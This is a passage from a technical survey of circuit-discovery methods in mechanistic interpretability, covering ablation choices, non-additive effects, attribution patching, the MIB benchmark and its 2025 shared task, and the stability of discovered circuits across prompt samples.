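Replacing a component's output removes information, but it can also add some. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and a later layer uses only the square of this output. The square is always 1, so the component gives the later layer no information about the prompt. But the mean output is 0, so mean and zero ablation both change the square to 0, a value the later layer has never received. This may break the behaviour and make the component look important. Replacing the output with its value on another prompt avoids this problem, because the square is still 1.

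Patching in a value from another prompt can cause a different problem if the sign matters. If +1 favours "Mary" and −1 favours "John", patching in −1 removes the evidence for "Mary" and also adds evidence for "John". This is why, in Wang and colleagues' test of the S-inhibition heads, swapping who does the giving made the model prefer the wrong name instead of leaving it undecided.

Zhang and Nanda used denoising to compare two ways of corrupting the input, swapping a key word for a similar one and adding large random noise to its embedding. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16. Earlier work had taken this peak as the place where the model recalls facts. With word swaps, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

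Tests on the IOI circuit gave a reason to distrust noise. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names reversed which name they attended to, but with noise they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Noise apparently disrupted parts of the mechanism that this patch could not repair. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word swaps, but they call their explanation tentative. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did.

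The results also depend on which words are corrupted. When they corrupted the second "John" and measured the logit difference, patching detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. The corrupted prompt defines the task, as in the earlier example of Merkel and Biden. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow changes to explore a circuit and a wide range of changes to confirm it.

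Even the right intervention can miss a component if the metric can't change enough to show its effect. After the name swap, the original correct answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027. One negative name mover had an effect of −0.022, so it went undetected. The logit difference has no such lower bound, and they detected both negative name movers with it.

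### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons why replacing an activation can harm a model. Deletion removes information that the model needs, and "spoofing" inserts misleading or inconsistent information. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

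*a*\* = arg min_*a* E_*x* [*L*(*M*_c(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))]

Here *M*(*x*) is the full model's output on prompt *x*, *M*_c(*x*, *a*) is its output with component *c* set to *a*, and *L* measures the difference between them. The average is over all prompts for the task. There is no formula for *a*\*, so gradient descent approximates it, starting from the component's mean output. In the example with the squared output, the best constant is +1 or −1, and the measured effect is correctly zero.

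No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best one. This applies to zero ablation, mean ablation and values from randomly chosen prompts, but not to values from a paired prompt, because those depend on the clean prompt and can retain some of its information.

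Li and Janson compared these replacements for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on IOI. For the median component, the second column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from paired prompts.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
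|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value from a paired prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation comes from the choice of constant rather than the loss of information. The agreement between optimal ablation and paired prompts is useful because many behaviours have no obvious corrupted prompt, and optimal ablation does not need one. Removing everything outside a circuit also did less damage with optimal ablation. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the output differed from the full model's by 32% less than with paired-prompt ablation and 62% less than with mean ablation.

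A component can score low even if the behaviour depends on it. If it sends the same vector on every IOI prompt, the best constant is that vector, and the component scores 0. Fitting the constant to the task can also let it encode facts about the prompts as a group. If "Mary" were the right answer on most of them, a constant that favours "Mary" would reduce the damage. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, since every possible constant may give the later layers some information.

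The best constants also depend on which other parts are ablated, so each candidate circuit needs new ones. This makes the method impractical with ACDC, which considers thousands of circuits, and with EAP, which scores each edge separately. Li and Janson instead optimized the constants and the choice of edges together by gradient descent.

### Effects that do not add up

Circuit descriptions often reuse a component's effect as though it would stay the same after changes elsewhere. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test of this assumption. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the logit difference when an earlier head's output is set to *u* and a later head's to *v*, with 0 standing for the clean value. The test computes

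*T* = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

If the two effects add, *T* is 0. For the two redundant components, *T* is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If a behaviour needs both components, so that *M* = *ab*, *T* is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1. Removing either component then has an effect of −1, and so does removing both, whereas additive effects would give −2.

Ordinary patching does not provide all four terms. Patching the earlier head lets the later one recompute its output, so the experimenter observes neither *Y*(*u*, 0) nor *Y*(*u*, *v*). Measuring each one takes an extra forward pass.

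Without the missing runs, many explanations remain possible. Suppose the metric is a cubic polynomial in two heads' outputs, and the later head responds linearly to the earlier one. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but single patches can determine only seven independent combinations of them, leaving three (30%) undetermined. With five heads, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and single patches determine only 16 combinations, leaving 40 (71.4%) undetermined.

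Kadu and colleagues ran the test on pairs of S-inhibition and name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, and the effects were nearly additive. In the median run, the typical size of *T* was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Individual combinations deviated more from additivity, with a median worst case of 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the interactions were also small and met the size limits the researchers had set in advance for all eight sentence templates.

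The test shows only that the two outputs combine almost additively once both are set. It doesn't show that the heads work independently, because S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and fixing the name mover's output removes this effect from the test. The researchers also couldn't predict *T* from single patches. A cubic model fitted to those patches had a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming that *T* is 0.

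Zhang and Nanda found larger departures from additivity in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted factual prompts with noise, then restored the outputs of neighbouring MLP layers, either together or one at a time. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the largest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the largest sum of the separate effects. These effects were measured in probability, which is not linear in the logits, but the joint effect was also typically at least 20% larger than the sum with other metrics and corruptions. Several layers may build up the answer together, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from passing between them.

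There are quickly too many joint tests to run. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Its 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs. ACDC avoids testing every pair by testing each edge with the previously removed edges still ablated, but this covers only one sequence of removals. Kramár and colleagues look for missed components by testing random subsets, which covers more combinations but averages over them, so it does not identify which components interact.

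Gradients could make conditional tests faster. If a researcher corrupts *a* in the first example and then computes the gradient, the slope for *b* is 1, which reveals the redundant component. One such run gives estimates for all the remaining components. Repeating it for every head in GPT-2 Small would take 144 forward and 144 backward passes per prompt pair, plus the initial runs, instead of the 10,296 forward passes needed to ablate every pair of heads. The estimates would still have the usual gradient errors, and the method could still miss groups of three redundant heads.

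### Which failures gradients share

Attribution patching approximates exact patching, so it shares the problems of changing one component at a time. It also adds its own errors, but it can avoid some reactions that appear only after a large intervention. The table compares exact noising with a gradient taken at the clean run.

| | Situation | Exact noising | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Either of two components is enough | misses both | misses both |
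| Shared | A later layer always removes part of a component's output | measures the net effect | estimates the net effect |
| Shared | The corrupted prompt leaves the component's output unchanged | gives 0 | gives 0 |
| Gradient only | The clean run is in a flat region, but the corrupted value is not | measures the change | can miss the change |
| Gradient only | Direct and indirect effects nearly cancel | measures the remainder | can make the remainder far too small |
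| Gradient only | The metric is KL divergence from the clean run | measures the change | gives 0 |
| Ablation only | A backup acts only after a large change | includes the compensation | leaves it out |
| Ablation only | Zero or mean ablation creates an abnormal state | includes the model's reaction | extrapolates from the clean run |

GIM's treatment of the softmax addresses the first row by estimating the effect of changing redundant attention scores together. The last two rows apply only to gradients taken at the clean run. EAP-IG also runs the model on blends of two prompts, which can be abnormal inputs too.

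In the last two rows, the gradient may disagree with exact patching without being the worse guide. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference, and a backup adds 0.7 only once the head's output has fallen by more than half. Exact patching gives an effect of −0.3 and the gradient gives −1. The gradient mispredicts the result of the patch but correctly measures the head's contribution on the clean run. The same two numbers could also come from a curve that flattens out, as in the worst overestimates that Syed and colleagues found. For a head that acts directly on the output, a researcher can distinguish the two cases by repeating the exact patch with all later components frozen at their clean values. If the effect grows to about −1, later components were compensating, and if it stays near −0.3, the gradient overestimated the head.

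## Scored edges and working circuits: what benchmarks show

Researchers score edges to assemble a circuit, but accurate scores don't guarantee a working circuit. Studies judge a method by how well its scores agree with exact patching, how much its circuit overlaps with a known one, and how faithful its circuit is. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

### Overlap without faithfulness

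For each task, Hanna and colleagues picked the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit. The chosen circuit's faithfulness was 0% for IOI and 51% for Greater-Than. Counting shared components is a weak test because a circuit can include the right components without the connections they need.

Counting shared edges is stricter, but it gives every edge the same weight. If a behaviour depends on a chain of ten edges, a circuit with nine of them overlaps by 90% and may recover none of the behaviour. Similarly, on subject–verb agreement at around 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more components and edges with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, yet it was far less faithful. EAP's circuit probably lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

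Agreement with exact patching isn't a reliable guide to faithfulness either. EAP's full ranking agreed with exact patching better than EAP-IG's did, but EAP still gave less faithful circuits. The known circuit can also be a poor standard. For example, the hand-traced Docstring circuit on average scores a wrong answer higher than the correct one.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Across all pairs, component overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but much of that correlation comes from pairs with very low or very high overlap. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, and the capitals circuit had 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't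 predict this difference. The hypernymy circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the *n* edges with the highest scores. This can select an edge into a component that has no route to the output, or an edge out of a component that receives nothing from the input. Such edges can't carry information from the input to the output, so researchers usually remove them before testing the circuit. Hanna and colleagues' greedy construction searches backward from the output, which ensures that every selected edge has a route to the output, but some may still have no route from the input.

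Suppose a model has two heads in the same layer, A and B. The edges score 0.9 (input → A), 0.3 (A → output), 0.1 (input → B) and 0.5 (B → output), and the circuit is allowed two edges.

| Rule | Edges chosen | Left after removing unconnected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | input → A, B → output | nothing |
| Greedy from the output | B → output, A → output | nothing |
| Best connected pair | input → A, A → output | both edges |

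Both common rules fail here, although a good two-edge circuit exists. Hanna and colleagues think finding the best connected circuit is probably NP-hard. If so, no known algorithm can do it quickly on every large graph.

The choice between signed and absolute scores matters too, because only absolute scores keep the edges that work against the right answer.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Besides IOI, the tasks are two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset, in an easy and a challenge set. The colour questions contain their own answers,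 so they test whether a model can pick the right letter rather than what it knows. MIB includes only the eleven combinations of model and task in which the model does the task well.

Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. MIB measures the faithfulness of each one by giving all other edges their values on a corrupted prompt with a different right answer. It then summarises the results in two numbers:

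CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*_k) d*k*  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*_k)| d*k*

The faithfulness curve plots *f*, the faithfulness of circuit *C*_k, against *k*, the fraction of edges in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A circuit with twice the full model's logit difference therefore raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

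Randomly scored edges get a CMD of about 0.75. A method gets this score if every circuit up to 50% of the edges recovers nothing, because the trapezoidal rule draws a straight line from 0 at half the edges to 1 for the whole model. Small circuits have little effect on the score. A method whose circuits recover nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would have a CMD of only 0.034. In GPT-2 Small, 2% is 650 edges, roughly the upper limit of what Hanna and colleagues were aiming for. A method can therefore score 0.03 and still fail completely at the sizes that researchers most want to study.

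MIB also includes a small transformer with six layers of four heads each, trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. For this model, Mueller and colleagues report the AUC for recovering the circuit's edges, where higher is better. The table gives CMD for the four language models and AUC in the last row. One version of EAP-IG blends the embeddings, and the other blends the components' activations. The learned mask is described below.

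| Task and model | Random | Exact edge patching | EAP | EAP-IG, embeddings | EAP-IG, activations | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
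| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | – |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | – |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | – |
| Known circuit (AUC) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

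Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended embeddings performs best on average. On CMD it narrowly leads plain EAP, with four wins, four ties and three losses, and most of the difference in the averages comes from IOI on Qwen-2.5. On CPR it beats EAP in all eleven combinations. It recovers the known circuit slightly less well than EAP does, so which method ranks higher depends on the measure.

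Node-level methods score components and then include all their outgoing edges. They generally did poorly because each component uses up many edges. The exceptions were in CPR, where a node-level version of integrated gradients had the highest baseline score on MCQA for both Gemma-2 (1.71) and Llama-3.1 (1.87).

### Exact patching on Qwen-2.5

Exact patching measures patching effects without approximation, but its benchmark results were mixed. It had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Its AUC on the known circuit was 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues report no results for it on the larger models because they left out any method that needed more than a week.

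They suggest two explanations for exact patching's poor results. It was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes the average effects noisier. It also measures each edge separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are ablated together.

Separate scoring can't be the whole explanation, because EAP estimates the same separate effects and scored 0.15 on this task. Something else must have made the exact scores worse than the approximation. The smaller sample is a plausible cause, but Mueller and colleagues did not test this by running the other methods on equally few examples.

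The selection rule may have contributed as well. For IOI on Qwen-2.5, the two measures give opposite pictures of EAP and exact patching:

| Method | CPR (signed ranking) | CMD (absolute ranking) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 1.63 | 0.02 |

Ranking edges by their signed exact-patching scores gave circuits far better than random ones, so the scores contained useful information. Ranking by the absolute values of the same scores worked badly, perhaps because the circuits included too many edges that work against the right answer. EAP did better with absolute scores than with signed ones, which could happen if it often gets the size of an effect right but the sign wrong. These explanations are guesses, but they could be tested by applying both ranking rules to each method's scores and calculating both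 measures.

### Learning a mask over all the edges

Training a mask with many edges ablated at once avoids having to score each edge separately. This works like Subnetwork Probing, one of the methods compared with ACDC in 2023, but learns a number for each edge instead of each component.

The learned mask in MIB is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which comes from Li and Janson. It keeps an estimate θ of the probability that an edge belongs in the circuit. On each training step, it draws a weight α for every edge, where α = 1 leaves the edge clean, α = 0 gives it its corrupted value, and anything between blends the two. With *w* = θ(1 − θ), the rule is:

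- α is a random number between 0 and 1 with probability *w*.
- α is 1 with probability θ − *w*/2.
- α is 0 with probability 1 − θ − *w*/2.

For an edge with θ = 0.5, UGS blends the values a quarter of the time and otherwise keeps or ablates the edge equally often. At θ = 0.9, it keeps the edge 85.5% of the time, blends 9% of the time and ablates 5.5% of the time. UGS therefore blends most often for edges whose status is still uncertain. The training loss is the sum of the KL divergence from the full model's output and a penalty for keeping edges. The final θ values serve as scores.

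UGS ablates random combinations of edges, so an edge's value depends on which other edges are missing, as it does in a finished circuit. In MIB, UGS matched EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 Small and nearly matched it in Qwen-2.5. It did worse on MCQA, where it scored 0.20, behind even plain EAP at 0.07 (lower is better). MCQA has only 110 training examples, which may be too few to train a separate value for each edge. UGS had CPR values of 0.97 to 1.17, low for a good method, because its loss penalises any departure from the full model, including improvements.

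The main obstacle to running UGS is memory, because every component needs its own blend of all earlier outputs and back-propagation has to pass through all these blends. Mueller and colleagues could not run it on the larger models with an 80-gigabyte GPU, even with one example at a time.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Most of the methods built on existing EAP and EAP-IG scores, either by combining them or by improving how edges are selected from them.

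In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged each edge's scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, which worked better than taking the highest or lowest score. They also used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for edge pruning, another learned mask, so that this slower method would begin near a good solution. Their hybrid method averages the edge-pruning scores with the other three sets.

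Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the same main title, kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how they turned them into a circuit:

- **Stable signs:** They recalculated the scores on ten resampled datasets and kept only edges whose scores were consistently positive or consistently negative.
- **A quota of positive edges:** They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest by absolute score. With a quota of 60% and room for 100 edges, the first 60 must support the right answer.
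- **Integer linear programming:** Instead of building the circuit greedily, they used a solver to find the set of edges with the highest total score. Every component in the circuit must have an edge in and an edge out, apart from the input and the output. In the example with heads A and B, this finds the working pair.

On the validation data, the stability filter improved CPR in all six combinations of task and model but worsened CMD, which rose from 0.025 to 0.285 for IOI on Qwen-2.5. The solver found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy construction did, but they were hardly more faithful. On the public test set, the solver with the quota improved CMD by at most 0.003 in four of six combinations and worsened it in the other two. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are the limiting factor. Summing scores also assumes that the edges' effects are additive, so even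 perfect scores for single edges might not help the solver much.

The next table compares the entries with MIB's baselines on the private test set, which participants could not see. The baseline scores come from Mueller and colleagues' private results, because those that Arad and colleagues list alongside the entries match the public results.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 |
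|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| Average of three methods | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

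Combining methods clearly improved CPR but improved CMD less. On CMD, EAP-IG with blended activations, which was already in MIB, did about as well as the entries. Better edge selection did not improve CPR over EAP-IG with blended embeddings in these columns. It did raise CPR from 2.04 to 2.39 on IOI in Llama-3.1, but on MCQA in the same model its CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

Mondorf's and Nikankin's teams could each claim the best (lowest) CMD. Mondorf and colleagues report the lowest scores on the leaderboard, and their hybrid has the lower average across the three CMD columns, at 0.030 against 0.037 for Nikankin's team. Arad and colleagues single out the CMD results of Nikankin's team, which scored lower in both IOI columns. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, and they did not compare how much computation the methods used.

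The third team, Brunello and colleagues, measured the effects of whole paths from input to output. On IOI, their method had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen-2.5, much the same pattern as exact edge patching. A method that works well on GPT-2 can therefore fail on a model only about four times as large.

### Newer methods and circuits that outperform the model

Several newer methods have since been tested on MIB. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluated RelP, which replaces gradients with propagation rules, on the five Llama-3.1 tasks. Compared with the original benchmark's baselines, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) found circuits with CMD and CPR comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

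A high CPR can be misleading because a circuit's faithfulness can rise above 1 when it leaves out parts of the model that make the right answer less likely. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own method, which accounts for interactions between edges, with another recent method, Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for faithfulness but also the worst CMD. Most of its CPR lead on MIB came from the part of the curve above 1. If the aim is to explain what the model does, that part of the lead shouldn't count in Matryoshka Attribution's favour.

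### The ablation changes the grade

The same circuit can receive very different faithfulness scores depending on how researchers test it. Miller and colleagues list six choices in the test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or edges, what replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

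Miller and colleagues' main example is the IOI circuit, which was found by hand and recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference in the original test. That test replaced whole components outside the circuit with their average values at specific token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of components, the score rose substantially, and with specific positions the median was well above 100%. Scores were lower when they used corrupted values instead of averages, or ablated at every token position. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

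Edge ablation at specific positions most closely matches Wang and colleagues' proposed circuit, so a median above 100% is a problem for the circuit as well as the test. Miller and colleagues argue that with other settings, researchers might have added or removed different edges.

The share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The ratio can be very large on prompts where the full model is nearly undecided, and on some IOI prompts it reached tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which hides this variation, so a circuit can match the model on average while being far off on many prompts.

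The replacement value also determines what counts as a failure. In one task, Pythia-2.8B names an athlete's sport, choosing among three. Replacing all activations with averages reduces accuracy to chance, about one third. Replacing them with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport reduces it to 0%, because those values carry evidence for the wrong sport. The hand-found circuit also scored 0% when tested with such values. That circuit came from an attempt to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every edge it needs, so the result doesn't refute the original claim.

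Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of defining the task. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name should replace activations with zeros, while one who takes that expectation for granted should replace them with averages over similar sentences. But some choices have a right answer. For example, if a circuit consists of edges at particular positions, the test should ablate edges at those positions.

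It follows that a method has an advantage when it finds circuits with the same ablation that the test uses. MIB grades every circuit with corrupted values, and Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three different replacements:

| Replacement used to find the circuit | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | AUC: known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
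| Learned constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Corrupted values did far better than the other two replacements on GPT-2 but only slightly better on Qwen-2.5, and the other two recovered the known circuit slightly better. Mueller and colleagues expected corrupted values to do well because using them resembles the test, and because they isolate the difference between the two prompts more precisely. Grading the same circuits with averages would help separate these two reasons.

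*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, lets users vary the discovery method and the test independently. Its developers say that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, but the work they cite, by Miller and colleagues, showed large changes in the scores of fixed circuits, not a reversal in ranking. They are right, though, that faithfulness scores from different papers are hard to compare. Even on the same public test set, Mueller and colleagues report a CPR of 3.20 for the EAP-IG baseline for IOI on Gemma-2, while Nikankin and colleagues, who built the circuits greedily, report 5.62.

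## Whether the same circuit is found again

Each benchmark score above comes from a circuit found on one set of prompts. If a second set of prompts gives a different circuit, a researcher can't tell which of the two describes the model. A method is stable if small changes in how someone runs it leave the circuit mostly the same. The usual measure of stability is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67.

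Circuits can vary for four reasons:

- **Resampling:** the researcher draws new prompts from the same source.
- **Rewording:** the task stays the same but the sentences change.
- **Settings:** the researcher changes the estimator, the type of ablation or the way of averaging scores.
- **Single prompts:** an edge's effect, or a circuit's faithfulness, differs between prompts in the same set.

### Accurate scores and different circuits

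Exact patching measures an edge's effect on each prompt without error, but the circuit depends on an average over the sampled prompts and on a cutoff. Suppose the circuit has room for one more edge and there are two candidates. Their average effects over all possible prompts are 0.104 and 0.100, and each effect varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 prompts, the researcher will choose the weaker edge about 29% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this almost never happens. Many edges in a real circuit lie close to the cutoff, so small differences between samples can change much of the circuit.

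### Resampling with EAP-IG

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG vary in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each task, they made 100 bootstrap samples by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

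| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
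| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that sampling noise changes the circuit more than a shift in wording does, but the comparison between columns is weak evidence for this. Bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new samples of the same size, yet the circuits found from them overlapped far less and performed worse. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts with bootstrap samples and on 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the datasets probably differed in other ways too.

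The IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model were also tiny, with 3 to 12 edges depending on the settings, and they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of only 0.75, and instability among circuits that mostly fail is weak evidence about circuits that work. IOI in GPT-2 Small is a better test because those circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. Their bootstrap overlap was 0.67.

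The researchers also patched every edge of GPT-2 Small exactly, on IOI and Greater-Than, to find out how much of the variation comes from the gradient. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was typically about half the mean. With EAP it often exceeded the mean, so the gradient adds variation to effects that already differ between prompts. Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean, which matters mostly for edges near the cutoff.

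Changing the settings also had large effects. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG used mean ablation and summed the scores, and another used corrupted values and took the median. The first found a circuit of 28 edges and the second a circuit of 10. They shared three edges, which gives an index of 0.086. If the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would still have been only 0.36. Both circuits gave a different answer from the model on about a fifth of prompts, so they were equally good by this measure.

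The circuits look more consistent if we count how often each edge appears. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, found with many combinations of settings and samples, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. The edge from MLP layer 10 to the logits was in 91.5% of the circuits, but only a handful of edges were in more than 80%. A small set of edges seems to recur while the rest vary, and a Jaccard index doesn't show this because it counts all edges equally.

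Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least 0.8, which only one of the eight combinations in the table reaches. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings and vary the corruption, because circuits in GPT-2 Small changed with the amount of noise added to the embeddings.

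### CEAP

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the resampling variance to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG gives every step's gradient the same weight, as if the activation moved at a constant speed between the two prompts. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

score = Σ_k ∇*m*(*x*_k) · (*a*_{k+1} − *a*_k)

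Here *x*_k is the *k*th blend of the two prompts and *a*_k is the activation it produces. Suppose the input *x* moves from 0 to 1, and two activations, *a* = *x*³ and *b* = *x*, contribute *a*² + 0.8*b* to the metric. Patching *a* changes the metric by 1 and patching *b* changes it by 0.8. With many steps, EAP-IG scores *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.8, which reverses their order. CEAP scores them at 1 and 0.8, the same as patching.

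Wu and colleagues prove that when contributions add up without interacting, CEAP always orders them correctly, while EAP-IG may not. For a product of two activations that change together, CEAP divides the joint effect between them the same way EAP-IG does.

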